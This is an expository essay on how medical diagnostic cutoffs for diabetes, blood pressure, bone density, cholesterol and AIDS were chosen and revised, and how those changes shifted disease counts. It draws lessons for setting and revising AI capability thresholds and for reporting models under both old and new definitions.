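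By the 1990s many specialists thought the fasting blood sugar cutoff for diabetes, 140 mg/dL, was too high. It also didn't match the cutoff for the other accepted test, 200 mg/dL two hours after a glucose drink. *Simplifying the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus*, an editorial in a journal for family doctors, said that as a result, patients ill enough to develop complications were going undiagnosed.

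An international committee reviewed the cutoff in 1997 and used retinopathy to locate it, because no other complication is so specific to diabetes. Researchers rank people by glucose, divide them into ten equal groups, and plot the share of each group with retinopathy. If the share stays low and then jumps, the lower edge of the group where it jumps becomes the candidate cutoff. The committee used three studies, one of the Pima, one of Egyptians and one a US national survey. The jump came at 106 to 110 mg/dL, or at 108 to 115 mg/dL when people already on diabetes drugs were excluded.

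The committee nevertheless chose a fasting cutoff of 126. According to Mayfield (1998), in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus*, it kept the two-hour cutoff at 200 because so much published research had used that figure, although it had found that retinopathy in the US survey began to climb at 150 to 180. It then picked the fasting level that corresponded best to 200.

The bend was also hard to place exactly. WHO notes that researchers could reasonably have used the middle of the group instead of its lower edge, which would have given a higher figure. *The Association of Retinopathy and Plasma Glucose and HbA1c* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2016) applied two methods to the same 3,124 people in China. Retinopathy jumped in the top tenth of glucose readings, above 127 mg/dL, but ROC curve analysis gave a best cutoff of 117 mg/dL.

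### Better photographs and a stricter outcome

Later researchers questioned whether the bend existed. In the three original studies, doctors had examined eyes directly or taken a single photograph of the retina, so they missed a good deal of damage. Gerald Liew and Tien Wong (Retina Today, 2008) describe a study of 11,423 people in Australia and the United States. Graders who did not know which people had diabetes examined several photographs of each eye. Among people with low or normal glucose, 7 to 13 per cent had signs of retinopathy, compared with 2 to 4 per cent in the original studies. The share rose gradually with glucose, and the three groups in the study shared no threshold. The cutoff of 126 identified between 15 and 39 per cent of the people with retinopathy.

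But high blood pressure can also cause mild signs of retinopathy, so the better photographs may have recorded much damage that had little to do with glucose. *Glycemic thresholds for diabetes-specific retinopathy* (Colagiuri, Lee and colleagues, 2011) pooled nine studies with 44,623 participants and counted only moderate or worse retinopathy. The bend reappeared at fasting glucose levels of 115 to 122 mg/dL. Liew and Wong had seen no clear threshold for moderate retinopathy either, but the pooled study was about four times as large and is probably the better guide. It suggests that the bend is real but blurred, and lies a little below the official cutoff for diabetes.

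Colagiuri and colleagues also supported a newer test, HbA1c, which measures the share of haemoglobin in the blood that has glucose attached. It reflects glucose levels over the previous two or three months, and patients don't need to fast for it. In 2009 an international committee recommended diagnosing diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5 per cent, and in the pooled data retinopathy rates began to rise between 6.3 and 6.7 per cent.

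Even so, the two tests often pick out different people. *Classification and Diagnosis of Diabetes*, by Genuth, Palmer and Nathan, reports that between 17 and 78 per cent of people who meet the glucose criteria also meet the HbA1c criterion, depending on the population. The 2009 committee therefore advised doctors against mixing the tests. Two cutoffs set by the same kind of harm evidently aren't interchangeable, and AI developers face the same problem when they replace one test of a capability with another.

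### Prediabetes

The 1997 committee also named a range just below diabetes, from 110 to 125 mg/dL, mainly to identify people likely to develop the disease. This range is now commonly called prediabetes. In 2003 a committee of the American Diabetes Association (ADA) lowered the bottom of the range to 100.

The ADA's committee looked for the level that best predicted who would develop diabetes within five years, and took this to be the level with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This method implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. By the earlier rule for loosening a cutoff, it gives the best result only if a missed case is (1 − *q*)/*q* times as bad, where *q* is the share of people who go on to develop diabetes. If one person in ten does, the method weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, and the committee may never have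 considered whether that was right.

WHO refused to follow, objecting that a cutoff should rest on clinical and public health considerations as well as statistical ones, and that nobody had shown that treating the newly included people would prevent diabetes. These people were also at much lower risk than those in the old range. In Mauritius, about 15 per cent of people near the new cutoff developed diabetes within five years, compared with 30 per cent of those in the old range. A French study found 5.7 new cases a year per 1,000 men in the added range and 43.2 in the old one. An American study summarised by NEJM Clinician later found that people whose first raised reading was between 100 and 109 developed diabetes at a rate of 1.3 per cent a year.

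The lower cutoff did catch more future patients. In one US study, a cutoff of 100 mg/dL identified 70 per cent of the people who later developed diabetes, compared with 50 per cent for a cutoff of about 106. But the lower cutoff also labelled 40 per cent of the middle-aged population instead of 20 per cent. No level was obviously right, since among young Israeli men the risk of diabetes was already rising at about 86 mg/dL.

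The prediabetes label is also less stable than the diabetes label. Doctors need two abnormal readings on separate days to diagnose diabetes in someone without symptoms, but only one to diagnose prediabetes, according to the Australian Diabetes Educators Association (ADEA) in its *Prediabetes Position statement* (2013). When researchers retested people in the old prediabetes range within six weeks, between a third and a half were no longer in it, and most of those had normal levels. ADEA found no clear evidence on whether "prediabetes" works better as the name of a disorder or of a risk category, and patients may hear it as a disorder either way. An AI early-warning threshold could cause the same confusion if people take an alert to mean that a model is already dangerous.

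### Platt, Pickering and the continuum of blood pressure

The most direct argument over whether a cutoff marks anything real was about blood pressure. From the late 1940s Robert Platt, a physician in Manchester, argued that most hypertension (high blood pressure) was a distinct inherited disease, probably caused by a single gene. Among his patients' middle-aged siblings he saw two groups, one with normal pressure and one with high pressure. If he was right, the cutoff belonged in the gap between them.

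George Pickering, who worked in London and later Oxford, thought the gap came from small, selected samples. He and his colleagues measured people who had come to hospital for other reasons, and their blood pressure readings formed one smooth curve. Relatives of patients with hypertension tended to have somewhat higher pressure than other people of their age, but their readings didn't fall into two groups either. Pickering concluded that hypertension was one end of a continuum and that any dividing line was artificial.

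The evidence has since favoured Pickering. Geneticists have found a few rare single-gene forms of hypertension, but in most people hundreds of genetic variants each shift blood pressure slightly. Blood pressure is recorded as two numbers, systolic (as the heart beats) and diastolic (between beats), both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). In 2002 the Prospective Studies Collaboration pooled data on a million adults and found that between the ages of 40 and 69, each extra 20 mmHg of systolic pressure was associated with roughly double the death rate from stroke and heart disease. The pattern continued down to at least 115/75, well within what doctors consider normal.

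Some cutoffs on a continuum are better than others. In 1971 the British epidemiologists John Grimley Evans and Geoffrey Rose proposed defining hypertension as the blood pressure above which investigation and treatment do more good than harm. This definition applies the action threshold from decision theory. The right cutoff can therefore move even when the disease hasn't changed, because safer drugs make it worth treating people with lower blood pressure.

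### One trial and several cutoffs

The Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT), which reported in 2015, tested how far doctors should lower blood pressure. It enrolled 9,361 Americans aged 50 or over with a systolic pressure of at least 130 and a raised risk of heart disease, but without diabetes or a past stroke. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 in a randomly chosen half and below 140 in the rest. After a year, the two groups' averages were about 121 and 136.

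The organisers stopped the trial early, after a median of 3.3 years, because the results so clearly favoured the lower target. In the lower-target group, 243 people had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or another event the trial counted, compared with 319 in the other group. There were 155 deaths from any cause in the lower-target group and 210 in the other. However, 193 people in the lower-target group had serious acute kidney injury, compared with 117 in the other. This increase of 76 equalled the drop in heart and stroke events, though most of the injured kidneys recovered.

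In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their cutoff for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80, citing the SPRINT trial and much other evidence. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the change, and in 2018 European cardiologists kept 140/90.

The disagreement persisted partly because SPRINT compared two treatment targets rather than testing a definition of high blood pressure. Its participants were at high risk, and about nine in ten were already taking blood pressure drugs, so it couldn't show whether a healthy 40-year-old at 132/82 benefits from a diagnosis. *Widening Disease Definitions* (Doust, Treadwell and Bell, 2021) argues that supporters of wider definitions often assume that a benefit seen in severe cases carries over to mild ones, where it is likely to be smaller or absent. Trials of the lower target in people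 with diabetes also disagreed. ACCORD, which preceded SPRINT, found no clear overall benefit from aiming for a systolic pressure below 120, but BPROAD, a larger Chinese trial, found one in 2024.

Measurement was another difficulty. SPRINT's staff measured blood pressure with an automatic device after patients had rested for five minutes, often with nobody else in the room. Readings in ordinary clinics tend to be higher, so 130 in the trial may correspond to 135 or 140 there. AI developers find the same problem when they change their elicitation methods, because a number from one testing procedure can mean something different under another.

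Later guidelines agree more closely on treatment but still use different labels. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology kept hypertension at 140/90 but created a category below it called "elevated blood pressure" and recommended drugs for some people in it. The American bodies kept 130/80 in 2025. The table shows what each guideline recommends for someone whose pressure is repeatedly 135/85.

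| | US, 2017 | Europe, 2024 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Hypertension | Elevated blood pressure | Hypertension |
| Person at high overall risk | Drugs and lifestyle changes | Drugs if three months of lifestyle changes don't bring it below 130/80 | Drugs and lifestyle changes |
| Person at low overall risk | Lifestyle changes | Lifestyle changes | Drugs if three to six months of lifestyle changes don't bring it below 130/80 |

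A high-risk patient would probably be prescribed medication under all three guidelines, although only the American ones would diagnose hypertension. The low-risk patient would be diagnosed with it under both American guidelines but might be treated differently. The diagnosis alone is therefore a poor guide to what a doctor will do, and a determination that an AI model has crossed a threshold is also a poor guide to how anyone will respond.

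### Osteoporosis: from research category to treatment

Bones lose density with age, and fracture risk rises smoothly as density falls. Doctors report density as a T-score, which is how many standard deviations a person's bone density is above or below the average for young adults. In 1994 a WHO study group defined osteoporosis in white women as a T-score of −2.5 or lower, and called the range between −1 and −2.5 osteopenia.

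The group had no bend in the risk curve to guide it. It chose −2.5 partly because about 30 per cent of women past the menopause had a score that low at the hip, spine or forearm, which was close to the share who could expect to break a bone there in their remaining lifetime. The women with low scores were not necessarily the ones who would have the fractures, but the cutoff was good enough for the group's main purpose, which was to let researchers compare how common the condition was in different populations.

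Scanners became widely available, and in 1995 US regulators approved the drug alendronate for osteoporosis. Doctors and insurers needed a rule for deciding who should get the drug, and they soon began using the WHO definition for this as well.

Evidence for treating at a T-score of −2.5 came later. In 1998 the Fracture Intervention Trial reported on 4,432 women with low bone density but no spinal fractures. Alendronate cut fractures that came to medical attention by 36 per cent among women with T-scores of −2.5 or lower, but made no detectable difference among women with higher scores. The cutoff turned out to be a fairly good guide to who would benefit from that drug, though the study group couldn't have known this in 1994.

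The cutoff for osteoporosis, a bone-density T-score of −2.5 or below, was a poor guide to who would break a bone. In a study of about 150,000 American women past the menopause, published in 2004, 82 per cent of those who had a fracture within a year had T-scores above −2.5. Women above the cutoff were individually at lower risk than women with osteoporosis, but there were far more of them. Age matters too, since a woman of 80 is much more likely to break a hip in the next ten years than a woman of 50 with the same score.

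In 2008 researchers at a WHO centre in Sheffield released FRAX, a calculator that estimates a person's chance of a fracture over ten years from age, past fractures, smoking and other factors, with or without a bone scan. American guidelines then recommended treating people in the osteopenia range if their ten-year chance of a hip fracture was at least 3 per cent, a figure based on an analysis of when treatment was worth its cost.

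### Treating overall risk

Doctors made the same move earlier and more completely with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In the late 1990s, professional societies lowered the cutoff for abnormal total cholesterol from 240 to 200 mg/dL (Bandovas, Leal and colleagues, 2022, *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*). Guidelines for people without heart disease now mostly start from the overall chance of a heart attack or stroke. The American threshold for considering a statin became a ten-year risk of 7.5 per cent in 2013, and the British one became 10 per cent in 2014.

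A cutoff based only on cholesterol can select people who would benefit little from a statin and miss others who would benefit much more. Trials find that a moderate fall in cholesterol cuts the chance of a heart attack or stroke by roughly a fifth. A 45-year-old with high cholesterol but no other problems might have a ten-year risk of 3 per cent, which a statin would lower by 0.6 of a percentage point, so about 167 such people would have to take it for ten years to prevent one event. A 65-year-old smoker with average cholesterol might have a ten-year risk of 20 per cent, so only 25 such people would have to take it for ten years to prevent one event.

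WHO similarly suggested replacing the prediabetes category with a risk score that uses glucose as a continuous measure. In a comment on the retinopathy study, quoted by Medical News Today, doctors Mohamed and Evans saw the appeal of risk scores but asked what they would tell patients who wanted to know whether they had diabetes. They preferred to keep the existing cutoff until there was a better tool.

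Somebody still has to choose a cutoff for a risk score, such as 7.5 or 10 per cent, and a new calculator can reclassify people even if the cutoff stays the same. When researchers applied a newer American calculator, PREVENT, to a national sample, the average estimated ten-year risk fell from 8.0 to 4.3 per cent, although nobody's health had changed.

### What carries over to AI

Committees could correct these cutoffs because many people had gone on to lose their sight, have strokes or break bones. We have no such record of catastrophic harm from AI. Suppose 30 equally risky leading models have each been in use for a year without causing a catastrophe. At 95 per cent confidence, each model's yearly chance of causing one could still be as high as about 10 per cent. We also can't tell from this kind of record whether the chance rises with ability, and it mostly covers models with safeguards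 switched on.

Developers can study lesser outcomes instead. Researchers used retinopathy as a stand-in for blindness and other serious damage because it appears early and is easy to see. AI developers could plot models' scores on quick tests against how often novices complete a laboratory task, or how often testers break into a replica network, and look for a bend in the curve. Linking these outcomes to serious harm is harder. Nobody has followed an AI model from success in a laboratory trial to an epidemic, as doctors have followed patients from early eye damage to blindness. The link is easier to study in cybersecurity, where smaller attacks are common enough to count.

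A bend in such a plot would have to be interpreted carefully, because whether the diabetes studies found one depended on how they photographed the eye and which damage they counted. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step improves from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent. The rise is steep because the scoring is all-or-nothing, but if a real attack also fails whenever one step fails, the danger rises just as steeply. The danger from AI could therefore have a bend even though the risk from blood pressure has none, and developers would have to show that their scoring matches the way attacks work.

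Medicine's practice of basing treatment on a patient's overall risk is harder to apply to AI, because nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI against outcomes the way researchers check a heart-risk calculator against later heart attacks. This is another reason to rely mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues advise.

Medicine gives some support to fixed conventions. The fasting glucose cutoff of 126 mg/dL for diabetes has lasted for nearly three decades and gives doctors in different countries a common definition, although researchers still dispute where the bend in the risk curve lies. But the osteoporosis cutoff shows the risk of using a convention for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The proposal to halt AI development at a two-month time horizon carries the same risk, because METR designed the measure to track progress in AI, not to mark where danger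 begins.

Evans and Rose's definition also applies to AI. If a threshold is the level at which safeguards do more good than harm, a developer should lower it when safeguards become less burdensome or more effective, and may have grounds to raise it when they prove more burdensome than expected. Raising it, however, would look exactly like explaining the threshold away. Doctors can run a trial to find out whether a treatment's harms outweigh its benefits. An AI developer can measure a safeguard's burdens and how many dangerous requests it blocks, but must still estimate how much catastrophic harm those requests would have caused.

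## What a new definition does to the count

When a committee moves a diagnostic cutoff, the number of people counted as having a condition can change by millions overnight, although nobody's health has changed. A rise in measured prevalence, the share of a population with a condition, may therefore mean that more people are getting sick or that the definition has changed. Readers of AI safety reports have the same difficulty when a developer rewords a capability threshold and then announces which of its models have crossed it.

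### Four revisions applied to one survey

In the late 1990s, American expert panels adopted lower cutoffs for diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and overweight. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth Medical School worked out the combined effect in *Changing Disease Definitions* (1999). They used a national health survey from 1988 to 1994 that included interviews and examinations of a representative sample of Americans. They classified the same people under the old and new cutoffs, then scaled the results up to the adult population. Because the measurements were identical, the difference between the two counts came entirely from the definitions.

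| Condition | Old cutoff | New cutoff | Adults under old cutoff | Adults under new cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (fasting glucose, mg/dL) | 140 | 126 | 11.7 million | 13.4 million | 14% |
| Hypertension (mmHg) | 160/100 | 140/90 | 38.7 million | 52.2 million | 35% |
| High cholesterol (mg/dL) | 240 | 200 | 49.5 million | 92.1 million | 86% |
| Overweight (body mass index) | 27 to 28 | 25 | 70.6 million | 100.1 million | 42% |

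*The creation of the health consumer* (Iriart, Franco and Merhy, 2011) also gives these percentages. They can't be added together, because many people have more than one of the conditions. According to The Seattle Times' *Change a number, create a patient*, the two Dartmouth researchers calculated that 75 per cent of American adults had at least one of the four conditions under the new definitions.

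The extra 13.5 million people counted for hypertension were newly expected to take drugs, but many of them already had the diagnosis. Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin explain in *Changing The Rules* that the blood pressure committee had already recommended treating people with mild hypertension, but had accepted that some doctors would hold back. In 1997 it firmly recommended drugs for everyone with mild hypertension.

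### Moving the cutoff

The effect of moving a cutoff depends on how many people are close to it. In *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis*, Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 2017 to 2020 to calculate the share of American adults that different cutoffs would include.

| Measure | Share of adults included at each cutoff |
|---|---|
| Total cholesterol (mg/dL) | 240: 10%; 220: 20%; 200: 35%; 180: 54% |
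| Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | 126: 12%; 120: 15%; 110: 30%; 100: 61% |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 140: 14%; 130: 27%; 120: 50%; 110: 75% |

Lowering the glucose cutoff from 126 to 120 would add 3 per cent of adults, while lowering it from 110 to 100 would add 31 per cent. Far more people have readings near the average than very high ones, so each step towards the average tends to add more people than the last. When the American Diabetes Association lowered the bottom of the prediabetes range from 110 to 100, the official estimate of Americans aged 40 to 74 with prediabetes rose from 20.1 million to 41 million, as *More Americans at risk for diabetes* (2004) reported.

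The 2017 change to the American definition of hypertension, from 140/90 to 130/80, had a similar effect. In survey data from 2011 to 2014, 31.9 per cent of adults had hypertension under the old definition and 45.6 per cent under the new one. The share for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose only from 34.3 to 36.2 per cent, because most of the newly labelled people were advised only to change their diet and habits. The increase in prevalence was steepest among the young. For people aged 20 to 44, *Hypertension*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency, reports a rise from 10.5 to 27.5 per cent in 2017–2018 data when the new definition replaces the old. *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes* estimated that the American definition would raise prevalence in South Korea from 30.4 to 49.2 per cent.

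Such changes soon affect the figures in the news. The American Heart Association announced, in a report carried by the local news site Chapelboro, that 121 million American adults had cardiovascular disease in 2016, nearly half of all adults in the country. Without the people whose only problem was high blood pressure, the figure was 24 million. The new definition raised the larger figure, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, since many of those people would have had high blood pressure under the old definition too.

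A higher count doesn't show whether the added people are better off with the label. Some are overdiagnosed, meaning they fit the definition but the condition would never have harmed them. Welch and colleagues estimated how many, using a trial of cholesterol drugs in people with near-normal levels. Over five years, 5 per cent of the untreated group and 3 per cent of the treated group had a first major heart event. They projected that over 24 years, 22 of every 100 people would have an event without treatment and 14 would have one with it. Treatment would therefore help 8 people and fail 14, and the other 78 would never have had an event. They assumed that each person's risk stayed constant, but heart risk rises with age, so the true overdiagnosed share is probably lower than 78 per cent.

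A much wider definition sometimes identifies people at risk. In 2025 an international commission proposed defining obesity by measures such as waist size as well as by body mass index. *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort* (2025) applied the proposal to volunteers in a large American research programme. Prevalence rose from 42.9 to 68.6 per cent, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. The people added had a normal or only moderately raised body mass index, but they were more likely to have organ problems than people without obesity. The size of the increase therefore doesn't show whether the revision is good.

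### A more sensitive test

A count can also change under the same written definition if doctors start using a better test. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. The test and the definition of heart attack changed together in 2000, when European and American cardiologists adopted a definition based mainly on troponin, and Bandovas and colleagues report that the share of patients counted as having had a heart attack rose from 18 to 29 per cent.

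Later the test improved while the rule stayed the same. A troponin reading counts as raised if it is higher than the readings of 99 per cent of healthy people. Older tests couldn't measure such low levels reliably, so they missed readings just above that threshold. A trial published in 2018 measured the effect of a more sensitive test in ten Scottish hospitals, among 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack. The old test found 8,589 patients with heart damage, and the new one found another 1,771, an increase of 21 per cent. Only about a third of the extra patients had the classic kind of heart attack, caused by a blockage in an artery. Among the extra patients whose doctors saw only the old test's results, 15 per cent had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year, compared with 12 per cent of those whose doctors saw the new test's results. That difference could easily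 be due to chance.

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) lists more sensitive tests as one way more people can come to be counted as having a disease. It notes that the panel that redefined heart attack in 2012 warned of consequences for patients' state of mind, life insurance and careers.

The count also depends on which accepted test doctors use. The *2011 National Diabetes Fact Sheet* (2011) gives three estimates of diabetes among adults in the same American survey, each based on a different test with its official cutoff: 9.8 per cent with the HbA1c test, 10.4 per cent with fasting glucose and 12.7 per cent with the glucose drink. Most of these people already had a diagnosis, so these totals understate how much the tests differ. The share of adults with undiagnosed diabetes varied nearly threefold, from 1.6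 to 4.5 per cent.

When testers improve their elicitation between one AI model and the next, they can't tell from the scores how much of any rise is due to the newer model. The CDC faced a similar problem when it replaced the instrument its surveys used to measure blood pressure. It compared readings from the old and new methods and found the change made little difference to the estimated prevalence of hypertension. AI testers could likewise run their new method on the previous model.

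### A new risk calculator

The American cutoff for considering a statin, a ten-year risk of 7.5 per cent, came with a calculator based on people recruited decades earlier, when heart disease was more common. PREVENT, a calculator the American Heart Association released in 2023, uses much more recent data, so someone with a risk of 9 per cent on the old calculator might have 5 per cent on the new one and fall below the cutoff.

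Timothy Anderson and colleagues (2024) applied both calculators to national survey data, using a cutoff of 7.5 per cent for each. The number of adults who qualified for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke fell from 45.4 million to 28.3 million, and about 4 million of those who no longer qualified were already taking one.

PREVENT is probably more accurate, but that doesn't make the lower count right. The guideline committee chose the 7.5 per cent cutoff when doctors were using a calculator that gave figures nearly twice as high on average, so 7.5 per cent on the old calculator corresponds very roughly to 4 per cent on the new one. James Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated that if doctors switched calculators and kept the old cutoffs for statins and blood pressure drugs, Americans could have 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. An AI developer that adopts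 a stricter way of grading answers would need to check its passing score for the same reason.

### Better averages with nobody better off

Reclassifying patients can also make treatment look more successful than it is. Suppose seven people have cancer. Four are at an early stage and will live another 10, 9, 8 and 4 years, an average of 7.75. Three are at a late stage and will live another 3, 2 and 1 years, an average of 2. A new scan then shows that the cancer of the early-stage patient with 4 years left has spread, so doctors move that patient to the late-stage group. The early-stage average rises to 9 years and the late-stage average to 2.5, although nobody will live longer and the average for all seven is still about 5.3 years.

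Alvan Feinstein and colleagues (1985) called this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after an American comedian who supposedly joked that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. They compared lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients from between 1953 and 1964. The 1977 patients survived longer at every stage. But doctors in 1977 had new scans that revealed small spreads of cancer, so they put many patients in a later stage than earlier doctors would have. When the researchers grouped the patients by their symptoms, which the scans couldn't affect, most of the improvement disappeared.

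When people move from one group to another, the averages of both groups rise if those people are below the average of the group they leave and above the average of the group they join. Widening a disease definition usually has this effect, because the people it newly counts as patients are less healthy than most healthy people but healthier than most existing patients. Bandovas and colleagues warn that results for patients will then appear to improve even if treatment has no effect.

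The same could happen with AI incident reports. Say that three models below a capability threshold are involved in 1, 1 and 4 cases of misuse a month, and two models above it in 10 and 12. If the developer lowers the threshold so that the model with 4 cases moves above it, the average falls from 2 to 1 below the threshold and from 11 to about 8.7 above it. The developer could then truthfully report fewer cases per model in both groups, although the total is still 28.

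### Fewer cancers by definition

Counts can also fall when doctors rename a condition. One type of thyroid tumour looks like cancer under the microscope but stays inside a capsule. In 2016 an international panel led by the pathologist Yuri Nikiforov reviewed 109 patients whose tumours had not grown into or beyond the capsule. All were alive and disease-free after 10 to 26 years. Of 101 patients whose tumours had invaded the capsule or nearby vessels, 12 had a recurrence, a spread of the disease or another bad outcome. The panel removed the word "carcinoma" from the name of the non-invasive type and estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 people a year worldwide.

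The number of thyroid cancers therefore fell slightly, though the new definition prevented no tumours. Average survival among the remaining patients should also have fallen slightly, since the reclassified patients had the best prospects. The panel had a good reason for the change, because it had followed people with the condition for at least ten years and found no harm from it.

A count can also change while the definition stays the same. In South Korea, new diagnoses of the most common thyroid cancer rose 15-fold after doctors began scanning healthy people with ultrasound, while deaths from thyroid cancer stayed level. The rise in autism is harder to interpret. Recorded prevalence among American children rose from 6.7 per 1,000 in 2000 to 18.5 in 2016, which Bandovas and colleagues attribute largely to broader definitions. But prevalence had already reached 14.5 by 2012, and American psychiatrists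 used essentially the same criteria from 1994 to 2013, so greater awareness, better access to diagnosis or a real increase must account for much of the rise.

### The 1993 definition of AIDS

The CDC first defined AIDS in 1982, before anyone had identified HIV, the virus that causes it. The definition was a list of unusual infections and cancers that doctors had seen mainly in gay men. Women and people who injected drugs often died of other illnesses that HIV had made worse, including tuberculosis, bacterial pneumonia and cervical cancer. Because these illnesses weren't on the list, the CDC never counted many of these patients as having AIDS.

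This also cost them money. The Social Security Administration relied heavily on the CDC's definition to decide which people with HIV were entitled to disability benefits, so a woman too ill to work could be turned down because her illness was not on the list. In 1990 the lawyer Terry McGovern sued the government on behalf of such patients. The activist group ACT UP protested at government offices under the slogan "Women don't get AIDS, they just die from it".

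In 1991 the CDC proposed expanding its definition of AIDS to include everyone with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood. CD4 cells are the immune cells that the virus destroys, and a healthy adult has at least 500 per microlitre. Campaigners objected that poor patients often couldn't get the blood test, and pressed the agency to add illnesses too. After a public meeting in September 1992, the CDC added tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer. The new definition took effect on 1 January 1993.

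Health departments reported about 49,000 cases among adults and adolescents in 1992 and 103,500 in 1993. Just over half of the people reported in 1993 qualified only under the new definition, most of them through the blood test. About 48,000 would have qualified under the old one, slightly fewer than the year before. Much of the increase was a backlog of people whose CD4 counts had been low for some time. Once health departments had reported them, the total fell to about 80,000 in 1994 and 74,000 in 1995. Someone who looked only at these totals would have concluded that the epidemic had doubled and then begun to fade.

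To restore the old series, the CDC used the medical records of similar patients to estimate when people who qualified on the blood test alone would develop an illness on the old list. Leaving these people out would have made the count too low, because many would later develop a listed illness, and health departments had already reported them and would not report them again. If 1,000 people qualified on the blood test alone, and 30 per cent of similar patients had developed a listed illness within a year and another 20 per cent in the year after, the CDC would add 300 cases to the first year and 200 to the second. It added these estimates to the cases that already involved a listed illness and corrected for late reports. The rebuilt series rose slowly until 1995 and fell by about 6 per cent in 1996.

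The method stopped working soon afterwards. New drug combinations kept many people with low CD4 counts from falling ill, so the CDC could no longer use older records to predict what would happen to them, and it stopped making the estimates. Converting between an old definition and a new one works only while the relationship between them is stable.

### Five AI models under two thresholds

Developers have an easier task than the CDC had, because they can test the same model under both definitions. For example, a hypothetical developer releases five models in a year. Its biological threshold is at first a score of at least 60 per cent on a set of written questions. In July it decides that written questions are a poor guide to laboratory work, and changes the threshold to an uplift of at least 20 percentage points in a trial with novices.

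| Model | Released | Written questions | Uplift in the laboratory | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 45% | 5 points | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| B | March | 62% | 8 points | Crossed | Not crossed |
| C | May | 58% | 22 points | Not crossed | Crossed |
| D | September | 74% | 12 points | Crossed | Not crossed |
| E | November | 81% | 27 points | Crossed | Crossed |

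Of the five models, three cross the old threshold and two cross the new one. The totals are close, but the new definition changes the result for three models. With so few models, a developer should list each model's results instead of publishing only the totals.

If the developer judges each model only by the threshold in force at its release, it will declare that B and E have crossed. The record will make B look more dangerous than D, although D did better on both tests. It will also leave out C, which helped novices in the laboratory far more than B did.

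Publishing both classifications would correct these impressions and help outsiders judge the revision. D would have crossed the threshold two months earlier but does not now, so outsiders would want to know whether the reason for the change applies to D. However, the new threshold also covers C, which the old one missed. This makes the revision less suspicious, because a developer looking only for an excuse would be less likely to choose a definition that covered one of its own models.

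Health researchers already count cases under both old and new definitions. A CDC table puts the age-adjusted prevalence of hypertension at 31.0 per cent under the old definition and 46.6 per cent under the new one. *Risk factors for ischaemic heart disease in a Cretan rural population* reclassified measurements from 1988 under later cutoffs to compare them with new ones. This was possible because the researchers had the original measurements, not just a list of who had been ill. To do the same, AI developers would need to keep their old test questions, scores and testing methods.

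Counting under more than one definition would also help compare companies. *Impact of 4 different definitions used for the assessment of the prevalence* found that either 18.7 or 30.7 per cent of one German sample had metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes, depending on the definition. AI companies also define their biological thresholds differently, so each could report how its model would fare under the others' definitions.

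A developer that replaces a faulty threshold can base its safeguards on the new one and still publish the old classification, purely for comparison, with an explanation of the fault. This addresses the objection a developer may raise that results under the old threshold would mislead people. Cost is a better objection, because a laboratory trial like the one at Active Site is too expensive to repeat for every old model. The developer could run both tests on the models it releases around the time of the change, and mark the older ones as untested under the new threshold.

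When a developer changes a threshold written in words, as Anthropic did in May 2026 with its threshold for novel weapons, it can judge the same evidence against both the old and new wording without running a new experiment. If its staff find the old wording too vague to apply, they can report that as evidence for the change.

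## Who draws the line and what they stand to gain

Judging the same models under a threshold's old and new wording shows which models the revision affects, but not why anyone wanted it. The people who write definitions often have a stake in them. In medicine, many who define diseases have had ties to companies that sell the treatments. In AI, the developer that writes a threshold usually also pays for the safeguards it triggers.

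### Industry ties on medical panels

Moynihan and colleagues looked for the most recent publications, between 2000 and 2013, in which an expert panel had changed the definition of a condition common in the United States. They found 16, covering 14 conditions. Ten widened the definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear.

Fourteen panels disclosed their members' interests. On average, 75 per cent of members had ties to drug, device or similar companies, mostly as consultants, paid speakers or recipients of research money, and 12 of the 14 panels had a chair or lead author with such ties. A member with ties typically had them to seven companies, many of which sold or were developing drugs for the condition in question. In 2003, for example, one panel created the category of "pre-hypertension" for people just below the cutoff for high blood pressure. Bristol-Myers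 Squibb, Merck and Novartis all sold blood pressure drugs, and each had ties to 8 of the panel's 11 members. Fewer than half of the panels mentioned possible harms from their changes, and none assessed those harms rigorously.

The study can't show that the companies' money led to wider definitions, or even that ties and wider definitions are associated, because it had almost no panels without ties to compare. Only one panel, on diabetes, reported no ties, and the effect of its change was unclear. If panels without ties also widen definitions about 60 per cent of the time, the ties made no difference. The one panel that narrowed a definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, had 17 members, of whom 15 had ties, including 13 with ties to Amgen, which sold a drug for the condition. Moynihan and colleagues also cite a study of advisers to American drug regulators, which found no significant correlation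 between the advisers' financial conflicts and how their committees voted.

Specialists can also favour wider definitions without being paid to. A cardiologist who has treated many strokes has good reason to want to catch high blood pressure earlier, and may rarely meet the people who took the drugs without benefit.

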